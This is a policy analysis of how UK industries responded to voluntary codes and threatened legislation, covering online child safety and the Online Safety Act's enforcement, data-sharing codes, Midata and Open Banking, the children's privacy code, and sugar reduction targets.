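In 1996 the Metropolitan Police found indecent images of children on UK newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. They wrote to internet service providers telling them to remove content, according to *Celebrating 25 Years*, a timeline by the providers' trade association, ISPA. The police believed the providers might be committing a publication offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, so the companies faced prosecution under an existing law.

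Talks between providers, the police and two government departments led the same year to an agreement that created the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose hotline for reports from the public opened in December 1996, according to the IWF's *Our history*.

An IWF analyst first decides whether a reported image is criminal, then traces the web address to the physical server that holds the file, because deleting it there also removes it from every site that links to it. If the server is in the UK, the IWF sends the hosting company a takedown notice. If it is abroad, the IWF has to work through partners in that country. The IWF's *Geographic Insights* reports that in 2025 the IWF sent 164 notices about 951 web addresses hosted in the UK, and that companies removed more than 88% of those addresses within 24 hours.

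The UK hosted over 18% of the world's known child abuse imagery in 1996. ISPreview's *IWF* (2004), a trade news report, put the share below 1% by March 2004, and in 2025 it was 0.3%. The timing is consistent with the IWF's hotline and the risk of prosecution driving the material off British servers. David Cameron credited the police and their child protection centre, CEOP, and their work is hard to separate from the IWF's.

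The fall in the UK's share is a less complete success than it looks. The hotline relied almost entirely on reports from the public until 2013, and British users may have been more likely to come across images on British servers, which would have inflated the early share. Much of the material also probably moved abroad. The IWF acted on 310,437 web addresses worldwide in 2025, 63% of them in the European Union. The UK count can also jump, as it did from 287 in 2023 to 987 in 2024, mostly because of a single website, according to the IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery*.

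Analysts also report a growing number of one-person hosting companies with a British postal address and servers in another country. These companies are harder to deal with than the providers of 1996, which were established businesses with a reputation to protect.

Even so, this is the best example of voluntary compliance online. The task was narrow, no mainstream group opposed it, the IWF could measure how long each removal took, and the police could still prosecute a company that refused to remove material.

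### Search engines and default filters

Cameron, then prime minister, made two sets of demands in his July 2013 speech *The internet and pornography* (Cameron, 2013), and he treated them differently.

In July 2013 David Cameron told search engines to return no results for a list of terms that only someone looking for child abuse images would use. The Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre would supply the list. He summoned the companies to report progress in October and threatened them with a law, saying the government was already looking at legislative options. Google and Microsoft, which had 95% of the search market, had argued that such blocking was impossible and wrong in principle.

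By 18 November both companies had made the changes. Google's covered 100,000 searches worldwide, and tests by the National Crime Agency found that the listed terms no longer returned abuse images or routes to them, according to the UK government's *PM hosts internet safety summit*. Cameron repeated that he would legislate if the companies did not keep this up. Funding of £1.5 million for the IWF was also announced at the summit, so that it could search for images itself for the first time.

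The threat probably mattered, since both companies gave up a position of principle within four months, but they were also under strong public pressure, and Cameron had just met the parents of two murdered girls. The official tests covered only the listed terms, so they did not measure how easily a determined searcher could find the images another way.

The demand on broadband providers concerned legal pornography. BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, which supplied almost nine in ten homes, agreed to offer a filter that would block adult sites on every device in a home. By the end of 2013, the filter would be preselected when new customers set up an account. By the end of 2014, the providers would make existing customers, almost 19 million households, choose whether to switch it on. Cameron asked Ofcom to report on progress and said he would "not hesitate to take further action" if children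 were not protected.

Three of the four offered filters by the deadline. Virgin launched its filter in February 2014, and about 65% of its new customers were still not being offered the choice when Ofcom reported that summer, according to Netimperative. By June 2015, virtually every customer had been given the choice, but fewer took up a filter, according to ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). The first column below comes from the Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, and the second from ISPreview.

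| Provider | Share of new customers using the filter, 2014 report | Share of all customers using it, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

The two columns count different groups, so TalkTalk's apparent fall does not mean that customers switched the filter off. Sky's figure was high in 2015 because it turned the filter on for customers who ignored the question, as the BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom* also explains. TalkTalk had seen a similar effect, as only 20% of its customers chose the filter when it first introduced the service, but 36% of new customers had it after TalkTalk ticked the box for them. How a company put the question seems to have affected take-up more than whether it asked.

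Many homes have no children, so low overall take-up does not by itself mean failure. Use by parents is a better measure, and it barely changed between 2015 and 2022. In 2015, 26% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 used their provider's filter, up from 21% a year earlier. In 2022 the figure for parents was 27%, according to ISPreview's *A Quarter of UK Parents Use Content Filters from Broadband ISPs* (2022). About half of the parents who did not use a filter in 2015 said they preferred to talk to their children.

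The providers had done what they promised, so by the test used for the press this counts as compliance without a law. But they had promised only to ask customers whether they wanted a filter. SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* explains that the government had told Ofcom to examine how each company offered its filter, not how well the filter worked. Cameron's trigger for further action was a failure to protect children, which the reports he had commissioned could not easily show.

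### The social media code and the interim codes

Section 103 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* required ministers to write a code for social media companies on bullying, insulting and intimidating behaviour. The code was only guidance, with no penalties and no regulator to enforce it.

Ministers consulted on the code from October 2017 and published a draft in May 2018. That month the Culture Secretary, Matt Hancock, invited 14 companies to talks, and four came. He told the BBC that the low turnout had given him "a big impetus" to legislate and that self-policing had not worked (*New internet laws pledged as social media firms snub talks*).

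The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for providers of online social media platforms* (2019), had four principles. Platforms should give people a clear way to report harmful conduct, deal with reports efficiently, explain the process in their terms and conditions, and tell the public what action they take. Its examples of good practice included acknowledging a report within 24 hours and either removing reported content or explaining why not.

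Platforms did not have to say whether they followed the code, so it produced no figures on compliance. They also had little to gain from following it, because they could expect legislation whatever they did. The code described itself as guidance in advance of the law proposed in the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*, which came out the same month.

The large companies did remove and report harmful content. Facebook reported removing more than 14 million pieces of terrorist or violent extremist content in 2018. American technology companies reported 69 million child abuse images and videos to the US clearing house in 2019, up from 45 million the year before. Like the ASA's count of changed advertisements, these totals depend partly on how much effort goes into looking, so they are not enough to show whether self-regulation was working.

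Ministers mainly complained that voluntary efforts were uneven. The White Paper noted that the terrorist group Daesh had used over 100 platforms in 2018, including smaller and more permissive ones, as the big companies removed more of its propaganda. It concluded that voluntary initiatives had "not gone far or fast enough". The Digital Secretary, Jeremy Wright, said that "the era of self-regulation for online companies is over" (the UK government's *UK to introduce world first online safety laws*).

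The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse published its findings on the subject in *The Internet Investigation Report*. John Carr, a former IWF board member, told the inquiry that everything took forever unless there was a catastrophe, and that nobody outside the companies could confirm they were doing what they said. The IWF could measure how quickly an image was removed from a British server, but outsiders could not check a platform's moderation in the same way.

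Facebook told the Inquiry that it welcomed codes and a regulator, and Apple said it was generally in favour, depending on the details. Microsoft thought regulation would reassure a public that no longer wanted to rely on companies' word. The companies gave up little by supporting regulation publicly when nobody had yet written the rules.

The White Paper promised interim codes on terrorism and child abuse by the end of 2019, to apply until a regulator was ready. Ministers published them a year late, in December 2020. The *Interim code of practice on terrorist content and activity online* had five principles. The *Interim code of practice on online child sexual exploitation and abuse* had twelve and was, in its own words, "voluntary and non-binding". It encouraged companies to check uploads against lists of known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, a technique called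 hash matching. Publishing data on the results was also optional.

Nobody seems to have counted how many companies followed either code. Once Ofcom had legal powers, it found file-sharing services that did not use hash matching, which suggests that voluntary adoption had been incomplete. Those services began using hash matching after Ofcom intervened.

### The abandoned age checks

Filters relied on parents to act, whereas Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required pornography sites to check that their visitors were adults. Parliament had passed the law, so the sites faced a reserve power.

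Ministers never brought the duty into force. The White Paper still described the checks as "forthcoming" in April 2019. That summer the government postponed them because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules. Later that year it dropped Part 3, saying its wider online law would achieve the same aim.

Part 3 lapsed as a threat. Sites could introduce checks voluntarily, but a site that did so alone would probably have lost visitors to its rivals, so it made commercial sense to wait. A rule that applies to all sites from the same date removes that problem.

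The Online Safety Act eventually supplied one. Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on age checks in January 2025, described in its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). The main duties to protect children began that July, eight years after the 2017 Act. By the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular dedicated pornography services had age checks and seven more had blocked UK visitors, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026).

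A site's age check may not work well. In May 2026 Pornhub introduced one that relies on signals from Apple about a user's age. In September Ofcom began investigating whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had tested it properly before adopting it.

### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Act covers services where users can post or share content, search engines, and sites that publish their own pornography. Since March 2025, services have had to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on them, take steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content when they become aware of it (SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025)). Since July 2025, they have also had to protect children from legal but harmful material. Services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age checks. A separate children's data code, made under data protection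 law, applies to many of the same companies.

Ofcom's codes recommend measures for meeting these duties, according to its *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*. A company that follows them counts as complying. It may use another method, but must be able to show that the method meets the duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which cut off a site's income or block access to it from the UK.

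The duties took more than seven years to arrive.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Ministers begin consulting on the Internet Safety Strategy green paper |
| May 2018 | Ministers promise new laws |
| April 2019 | The White Paper proposes a legal duty of care and a regulator |
| December 2020 | Ministers publish their full response and the interim codes |
| May 2021 | Ministers publish a draft bill |
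| October 2023 | The bill becomes law and repeals section 103 |
| December 2024 | Ofcom's first codes on illegal content reach Parliament |
| March 2025 | Duties on illegal content come into force |
| July 2025 | Duties to protect children come into force |

A company that judged in 2018 that the threat of legislation was real but distant was right. Seventeen months of the delay came after Parliament passed the Act, while Ofcom prepared the codes that companies needed.

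### Enforcement to late 2026

By October 2025, Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps. That December it issued its first sizeable fine, £1 million, to the pornography company AVS. Some peers and journalists thought Ofcom too cautious, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Enforcement then sped up, and *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes a £1.35 million fine the following February as the largest yet for missing age checks.

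Collecting the fines has been much harder. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in October 2026 that 11 providers had received 31 fines worth over £7 million (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

Most of the fined companies are small and based abroad, and some have deliberately incorporated where ownership is hard to trace. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site just for not paying a fine, and it can only start the process while the site is still breaking the rules. A site can therefore avoid being blocked by shutting out UK visitors the day before a hearing, and can reopen to them later. Griffiths asked the committee to consider closing both gaps. He expects larger companies to pay, since they usually have UK assets that bailiffs could seize.

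Enforcement can have an effect even when fines go unpaid. Ofcom fined the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy £730,000 in September 2026, and the site introduced age checks and then blocked UK visitors. First Time Videos paid its £80,000 fine and also blocked UK visitors. Both cases are in *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running log of the regime.

Ofcom has also got results without a fine. In April 2026 it raised concerns that Transfer.it, a file-sharing service run by Mega, had not properly assessed the risk of child abuse images. Ofcom gave the company time to fix the problem instead of opening an investigation. Mega redid its risk assessment and adopted hash matching, and Ofcom closed the matter. The voluntary interim code had recommended hash matching in 2020.

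The rules are still getting stricter. Since 30 September 2026 Ofcom has told higher-risk services, through its codes, to use hash matching against intimate images shared without consent. It opened its first two investigations under that programme in October. Of 25 high-risk services it had contacted, several were adopting a shared matching system and several had blocked UK users. In November it strengthened the measures on child abuse images (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

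Large platforms have so far faced more supervision than punishment. X now reports to Ofcom quarterly on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content, and sent its first report in October, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom has also been investigating X since the controversy over its Grok chatbot.

The evidence on outcomes is less encouraging than that on age checks. Ofcom's first statutory report on content harmful to children, published in October 2026, found no significant change in children's exposure in the nine months after the child safety duties began. Most children said they had seen harmful content within a four-week period. Ofcom called the lack of improvement "concerning". The legal duties have not yet produced the result that ministers said voluntary action had failed to deliver, though nine months is a short time and many services were still changing their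 systems.

Companies' own accounts also suggest partial compliance. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, 59% said they had mostly or fully implemented the Act, and 41% reported using a type of age check that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective. The survey was not representative, and not every service needs age checks. Ministers have already decided to go further by banning social media for under-16s, and the first regulations are due before the end of 2026.

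### Free expression and small services

Reidy, writing for Index on Censorship about Cameron's 2013 plans, thought it misguided and even dangerous to believe that technology could clean up the web. Reidy also objected that the speech had lumped child abuse images together with what children see online. Cameron answered that any adult could switch the filter off, but this protected subscribers more than websites blocked by mistake. Providers did not share their lists, so a site's owner had to approach each one separately, according to Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’*.

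One dispute about the Act concerns its reach, because Ofcom has fined foreign sites such as the message board 4chan. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) gives the usual reply, that the Act protects people in the UK and does not require a platform to restrict what users elsewhere see. This is a good answer for users abroad, but British adults still lose access to lawful material whenever a site decides that blocking the UK is cheaper than checking ages.

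Fines also give companies a reason to remove lawful posts, because they have more to fear from Ofcom than from a user whose photograph they wrongly delete. In its code on intimate images, Ofcom tries to limit this by asking services to manage false matches and have people review a suitable share of what the software detects. Whether that is enough will depend on how carefully companies do it.

The case for sparing small services is that a risk assessment or an age check can cost a volunteer-run forum nearly as much as it costs a much larger site. The IWF hoped the law would be flexible enough for companies of different sizes. The government responded by requiring Ofcom to assess how its codes affect small and micro businesses, according to SCL's *DCMS publishes long awaited full response to Online Harms White Paper*. The assessment may lead to lighter measures, but it does not reduce costs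 by itself.

A blanket exemption by size would be a mistake, though. Daesh spread to smaller platforms when the large ones became less hospitable, and Griffiths says Ofcom concentrated its early enforcement on small services because they posed particular risks. Transfer.it got a warning and time to put things right, which is a better model for small operators acting in good faith. That approach only works for companies that reply to Ofcom, and £30,000 of Xgroovy's fine was for failing to answer a request for information.

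## What have codes of practice on data sharing achieved?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, writes statutory codes that explain duties organisations already have. In 2011 ministers launched Midata, a voluntary scheme for energy, bank and phone companies to give customers their own data. Ministers later took a reserve power to compel the companies to do so.

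Midata is the closer parallel to the press and social media cases, and it ended similarly. Companies provided data files that few customers used, and ministers never used the power. The statutory codes have a mixed record. Large platforms changed many default settings just before the ICO's children's code took full effect, but there is little evidence of what the ICO's general data sharing code has achieved.

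### What happens to someone who ignores a statutory code?

The first data sharing code dates from 2011, according to SCL's *ICO publishes new Data Sharing Code of Practice* (2021). The *Data Protection Act 2018* required a new one with practical guidance on sharing personal data lawfully. The new code went before Parliament in May 2021 and came into force that October, according to the ICO's *About this code* (2021).

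As with other statutory codes, nobody can take an organisation to court merely for ignoring the code. But under section 127 of the Act, courts and tribunals must take its relevant provisions into account, and so must the ICO when it enforces the law.

If a housing association passed tenants' records to a debt collector without telling the tenants, the ICO would use the code to help decide whether this broke the duty of transparency in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Any fine would be for breaking the GDPR rather than the code, and could be up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. SCL notes that the code also includes optional recommendations on good practice that are not legal requirements.

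It is hard to tell whether the code has changed anything. The ICO wanted it both to give organisations confidence to share data and to stop them sharing it wrongly, so neither more sharing nor less would prove that it worked. An audit of the same organisations before and after 2021 would be a fair test, but none seems to have been published. The ICO is now reviewing the code because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to its *Executive summary*.

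The codes for public bodies have a more direct legal effect. Part 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets listed public bodies share information for purposes such as delivering services, recovering debt and detecting fraud, and opens some official data to researchers. Anyone using these powers must have regard to the relevant code, meaning they must consider it and should have a good reason for departing from it.

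Ministers can remove a body that ignores the code from the list of those allowed to share data. The Statistics Board accredits the people involved in sharing data for research and can withdraw their accreditation. Passing on personal information unlawfully can also be a crime under the Act.

There is no well-known case of a body losing its powers for ignoring one of these codes. That could mean public bodies follow them or that nobody checks very closely. The government's register of sharing agreements shows that bodies use the powers, but not whether they follow the codes. The *Explanatory Notes to the Digital Economy Act 2017* also list a duty to review how the fraud powers operate, but such a review would not necessarily examine compliance with the code.

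### Midata and its reserve power

Midata began with 26 organisations in November 2011, according to the UK government's *Next steps making midata a reality*. Its backers included Google, Visa, British Gas and RBS. They agreed to give customers their personal data in an electronic form that other services could read, so that a comparison website could, for example, find the cheapest energy tariff for a household's actual use.

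Energy suppliers made the most progress, but take-up by companies was disappointing overall. In July 2012 ministers consulted on a power to compel them. The UK government's *midata 2012 review and consultation* (2012) said the power would focus on energy, mobile phones, current accounts and credit cards. Ministers also said they remained committed to the voluntary scheme and would consult again in detail before making any regulations, so companies could expect plenty of warning before they had to do anything.

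Parliament passed the power in April 2013, in sections 89 to 91 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. The business department had promised to review by that summer whether and how to use it (BIS's *Enterprise & Regulatory Reform Bill*, 2013), but the conclusions came a year late, in July 2014. Ministers found no "strong objective case" for regulations for the time being, and promised to look again at energy in September and at the other sectors by the end of the year (UK government's *Midata voluntary programme*, 2014).

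Ministers had some grounds for holding back from legislating on midata. According to Out-Law's *Government steps back from threat to legislate on 'midata'*, all the large energy companies by then gave customers a data file in a consistent format, and the big banks had recently made a commitment of their own. Energy companies had also agreed to work towards giving comparison services automated access. MPs' concerns about the security of customers' data were another reason not to rush.

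In March 2014 the Labour MP Stella Creasy said midata had struggled to have any impact, and she wanted to amend the Consumer Rights Bill to speed it up (Privacy Laws & Business' *Energy companies agree to develop new data sharing systems*, 2014).

The promise of automated access in energy was not fulfilled. It depended on an application programming interface (API), a standard channel through which one company's software can request data from another's. Officials and companies worked on a design during 2014 and 2015 but did not reach a voluntary agreement. BEIS's *Implementing Midata in the Domestic Energy Sector* (2018) attributed this to "considerable first mover disadvantages and little incentive". A supplier that opened its data first would have made it easier for rivals to win its customers without finding it any easier to win theirs.

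Customers could still download a spreadsheet or scan a code printed on their bill. But people with limited computer skills struggled with both, and the data was not always good enough to compare. About 18% of gas and electricity customers switched supplier in 2017, and the government still thought it had to make switching easier.

In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended making midata compulsory for all energy suppliers. The government agreed in July 2018, five years after it took the power to compel them. Instead of using that power, it asked Ofgem, the energy regulator, to change suppliers' licences. BEIS admitted that energy midata had "been a long time coming". One advantage of a licence condition is that an existing regulator can enforce it and amend it as technology changes. But in 2025 the government was still gathering evidence on how an energy data scheme should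 work.

Ministers never made regulations under the 2013 power, so by the test used for the press the threat lapsed. The companies had done enough to make regulations look unnecessary in July 2014, and the work that would have lost them customers then stalled. They may have delivered the file download because ministers could easily verify it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the 2013 power with wider ones. It lets ministers require companies in a chosen sector to give customers their data, or to share it with firms the customers authorise. Companies have no such duty until ministers make regulations, so for industries without a scheme the 2025 Act is another reserve power.

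### Open Banking

Banks got a binding duty sooner, from the CMA rather than ministers. The CMA began investigating retail banking in November 2014. It found that only 3% of personal customers had moved their current account to another bank in the previous year. Around 90% of customers with standard or reward accounts in Great Britain would have gained about £92 a year on average by moving to a cheaper one.

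By 2016, banks had delivered midata as a file of past transactions that customers could download. The CMA's *Retail banking market investigation* (2016) called midata a positive development but found that it was not straightforward to use and that its usage "remains very low".

The CMA ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build a shared API standard, now known as Open Banking. A customer who wants to compare accounts gives an app permission to see their transactions. The app requests the data from the bank, which checks with the customer and then sends it, so the customer no longer has to download anything.

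| | Midata in banking | Open Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with a reserve power from 2013 | A CMA order on nine banks, from 2017 |
| How data moves | The customer downloads a file and passes it on | The bank sends it directly, with the customer's consent |
| Who enforces it | Nobody, unless ministers make regulations | The CMA |
| Use | "Very low" in 2016 | More than 10 million users in July 2024 |

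The last figure comes from Open Banking Limited, the company that runs the standard. The comparison is rough because the CMA gave no number for midata and Open Banking had much longer to grow. The total also includes people who only make payments through Open Banking, so it does not show that the CMA achieved its aim of getting more people to switch banks.

The order dealt with two of the problems that had stopped the voluntary energy scheme. All nine banks had to follow the same timetable, so none lost customers by going first. The CMA also made the banks pay for a new body led by an independent trustee, so that the work would not get "bogged down in debates between market participants". The banks had to publish basic information such as prices and branch locations by March 2017. The CMA expected transaction data to follow by early 2018.

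Some banks were late despite their legal duty. The CMA had to issue formal directions to several of them, and did not revoke Santander's until September 2021. In June 2023 it wrote to Allied Irish Banks about a delay to a feature for moving money automatically between a customer's own accounts (CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*). The duty gave the CMA something to enforce when a bank fell behind, whereas ministers had no such duty to enforce against the energy companies in 2015.

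The CMA's order was only partly responsible for British banks letting other companies access customers' accounts. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK planned to implement by January 2018, also required this, so the banks would have had to provide some kind of access without the order, though probably not through one common standard.

### The children's code

The Data Protection Act 2018 also required the ICO to write a code on how online services should treat children's data. The code came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to prepare. It covers any online service that under-18s are likely to use, even if the service is meant for adults. One of its 15 standards is that companies set children's accounts to high privacy by default, unless they can show a compelling reason not to. Another is that they switch off profiling, the use of personal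 data to predict someone's interests, by default, with the same exception.

The Age Appropriate Design Code has the same legal effect as the data sharing code, but its demands are much more specific. For example, anyone can open an account as a 15-year-old and check whether it is private by default.

Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, the year the code took full effect. Wood separated changes to default settings and permanent features, which protect children automatically, from tools that children or parents must switch on. The companies made 12 default changes in the four years before 2021 and 25 in 2021 alone. They announced 21 of those 25 in the summer and early autumn, around the September deadline.

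The changes match the code closely. In July 2021 Instagram began giving new users under 16 a private account by default. Google permanently turned off location history for under-18s, and all four companies restricted advertising based on children's profiles.

The timing and content of the changes make it likely that the code caused many of them, but none of the announcements mentioned it. Only five referred to any law, four to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media. Wood suggests that companies avoid praising regulation because they fear it will lead to more. That is plausible, but the evidence that the code caused the changes is still indirect.

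Other laws and public pressure were changing in the same years, and Wood concedes that some changes may reflect several laws together. Snap announced most of its changes in 2023, which fits the EU and UK online safety laws better than the code. It was often unclear from the announcements which countries a change covered.

Children and Screens' *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment* (2024) separately credited the code with 91 changes. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Children and Screens on UK's Age Appropriate Design Code Impact*, this count also relied on public announcements, but covered a wider set of services that included Amazon's marketplace. It adds little to the first count because it uses the same kind of evidence, with the same weaknesses. Companies choose what to announce, and when Wood wrote to 50 of them for information, eight replied, and only in part.

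The researchers also had some stake in the result. Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO. The centre that published the report is a joint project of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, whose chair, Baroness Kidron, led the campaign for the code. Others can check the researchers' method, since the report lists every change with a link, and they are frank about the method's limits.

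The number of changes platforms make does not show whether children are safer. A platform may make many small changes because it started from a worse position, and children can evade the protections by giving a false age. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, in Internet Policy Review, raises the possibility that platforms are learning to satisfy regulators while the underlying risks persist.

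A follow-up study in May 2026 strengthened that worry. It examined 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, and only five platforms replied to its requests for information (5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*, 2026). At the four largest companies, parental controls and other optional tools had overtaken changes to default settings as the most common type of change, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

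Some slowdown was to be expected, since a company can announce private-by-default accounts only once, and it does not mean the companies reversed their earlier changes. But parental tools shift the work from companies to families, and few parents use them, as was already clear from the broadband filters.

### Enforcing the children's code

The ICO's best-known early fine over children's data was £12.7 million against TikTok in 2023, for breaches between May 2018 and July 2020, before the code was in force (ThePrint's *UK watchdog fines TikTok $16 million for 'misusing children's personal data'*). The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 used TikTok in 2020, against its rules.

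TikTok challenged the fine as far as the Upper Tribunal (2026). It dropped its appeal and agreed to pay in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The breaches had ended six years earlier.

The ICO's current round of fines began in February 2026, more than four years after the children's code took full effect. It fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590, and then fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it did not check anyone's age until July 2025. The ICO concluded that Reddit had no lawful basis for using under-13s' data. Reddit had also failed to assess the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed 13- to 17-year-olds on the site (ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures*, 2026).

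Reddit appealed, and a tribunal was due to hear the case in March 2027, but the company withdrew in December 2026, making the fine final and payable in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit said that it still disagreed with the decision but wanted to put the matter behind it (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). The ICO has fared better than Ofcom, probably because TikTok and Reddit are large companies with British business to protect. Ofcom has collected very little from the small foreign sites it fined under the Online Safety Act.

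It is less clear that the ICO's action changed Reddit's conduct. The ICO sent Reddit its provisional findings on 8 July 2025, and Reddit introduced age checks for mature content the same month. But the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children also took effect that month and would have required much the same.

Reddit's new checks may not satisfy the ICO either. New users only have to declare their age when they open an account, which a child can easily get round, and the ICO is examining platforms that rely mainly on this method. The 2026 follow-up study found 11 platforms that still relied on self-declaration alone.

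## What happened when ministers threatened other UK industries?

Other British industries responded to threats about as unevenly as newspapers and online companies did. Of the five cases here, only the target for women on company boards was clearly met without a law. Device makers and supermarkets became subject to new Acts, food companies missed their target with little consequence, and ministers abandoned an anti-piracy scheme that Parliament had already approved. All five cases attracted a lot of attention, so they cannot show how often threats generally succeed.

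| Industry | Demand | Deadline | Backstop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks, 2016 | Less sugar | April 2018 | A tax, already announced | Tax in force, but most drinks avoid it |
| Food, 2016 | 20% less sugar | 2020 | Unspecified "other levers" | Lapse |
| Connected devices, 2018 | Follow 13 security guidelines | Review during 2018 | A warning of legislation | Law in force, 2024 |
| Supermarkets, 2008 | Agree to an ombudsman | None | A warning that ministers might create one | Law in force, 2013 |
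| Large listed companies, 2011 | 25% women on boards | 2015 | Possible quotas | Compliance without a law |
| Broadband providers, 2010 | Warn customers who share pirated files | None | An Act that needed a further code | Lapse, with a weaker voluntary scheme |
| Search engines, 2017 | Demote pirate sites | June 2017 | A warning of legislation | Agreement signed, effect unclear |

### Sugar: a tax on drinks and a target for food

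In March 2016 the government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax on drinks with added sugar that producers and importers would pay from April 2018. The same year it asked food companies to voluntarily cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in ten kinds of food that children eat a lot of, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate. In its childhood obesity plan, the government left open using other measures if progress was too slow, but did not specify them.

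The levy falls only when a producer cuts a drink's sugar enough to reach a lower tax band. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026) gives the current rates as 19.4p a litre for drinks with 5g to 8g of sugar per 100ml and 25.9p a litre for drinks with more. The producer of a two-litre bottle with 9g per 100ml therefore pays 51.8p. Cutting the sugar to 6g saves 13p, and cutting it to 4.9g saves all 51.8p.

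The final official assessment, the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), compares products bought in shops in 2015 and 2020:

| Change, 2015 to 2020 | Foods in the voluntary programme | Drinks under the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | −3.5% | −46.0% |
| Volume sold | +8.1% | +21.3% |
| Total sugar sold | +7.1% | −34.3% |

No food category reached 20%. Breakfast cereals came closest, with a cut of 14.9%. Yogurts fell by 13.5%, but chocolate fell by only 0.9%. Sweet spreads fell by 10.1%, largely because people bought more peanut butter, which has little sugar. In cafés, restaurants and takeaways, the average barely changed after 2017.

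Drinks companies made many of their changes before they owed any tax. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, against a forecast of £520 million, because many producers had already changed their recipes, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). Others kept their recipes and paid the levy. Average sugar in Coca-Cola's British drinks fell by 22%, compared with 66% for Suntory, which makes Lucozade and Ribena.

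The comparison is unusually good evidence because the same government wanted the same thing from both groups over the same five years, and officials measured them in much the same way. The groups also overlapped, since supermarkets sell their own brands of both cola and biscuits. The gap of more than 40 percentage points is too large for errors in the data to explain.

But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tax. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and water, but sugar gives chocolate and biscuits much of their bulk and texture. Shoppers may also have been moving towards diet drinks anyway, and the pandemic disrupted sales in 2020. The levy was also more than a threat, since companies knew its date and could calculate what they would owe. The comparison therefore suggests that a costly law that is sure to take effect works better than a vague warning, but it does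 not show that a firmer warning alone would have worked on food.

Milk drinks provide a little evidence on the technical objection that sugar is easier to remove from drinks than from food. The levy exempted them, but the voluntary programme covered them from 2018, with a target of cutting sugar by 20% by 2021. Sugar in pre-packed milk drinks fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020, so part of the gap between food and soft drinks probably exists because drinks are easier to change. But the Treasury had also said it would consider progress on milk drinks when it reviewed the exemption in 2020, so their makers risked having to pay the levy if they did nothing. Milkshakes served in cafés were outside the levy and faced no such review, and their average sugar content rose by 12.7%. That average is weak evidence because it counts rarely ordered and popular milkshakes equally.

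The milk drinks met their target, but in November 2025 the government announced that it would end their exemption from the levy in January 2028. It will also lower the levy's threshold from 5g to 4.5g of sugar per 100ml, which trade associations opposed. Drinks with between 4.5g and 4.9g make up about 11% of soft drink sales, which strongly suggests that companies are doing just enough to avoid the tax. Ministers promised not to change the levy again during this Parliament, partly so that producers could invest in new recipes with some confidence.

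The cut in sugar in drinks has lasted. Average sugar content fell 47% between 2015 and 2024, and the total sugar sold in these drinks fell 39.8%, according to *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* by the campaign group Action on Sugar. The food target lapsed, and although Parliament later restricted advertising of less healthy food, manufacturers still don't have to reduce the sugar in products such as biscuits. Ministers rejected a wider tax on food because of "significant practical difficulties" and now intend to make large food businesses report their sales of healthier food.

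### Connected devices: a code that became a law

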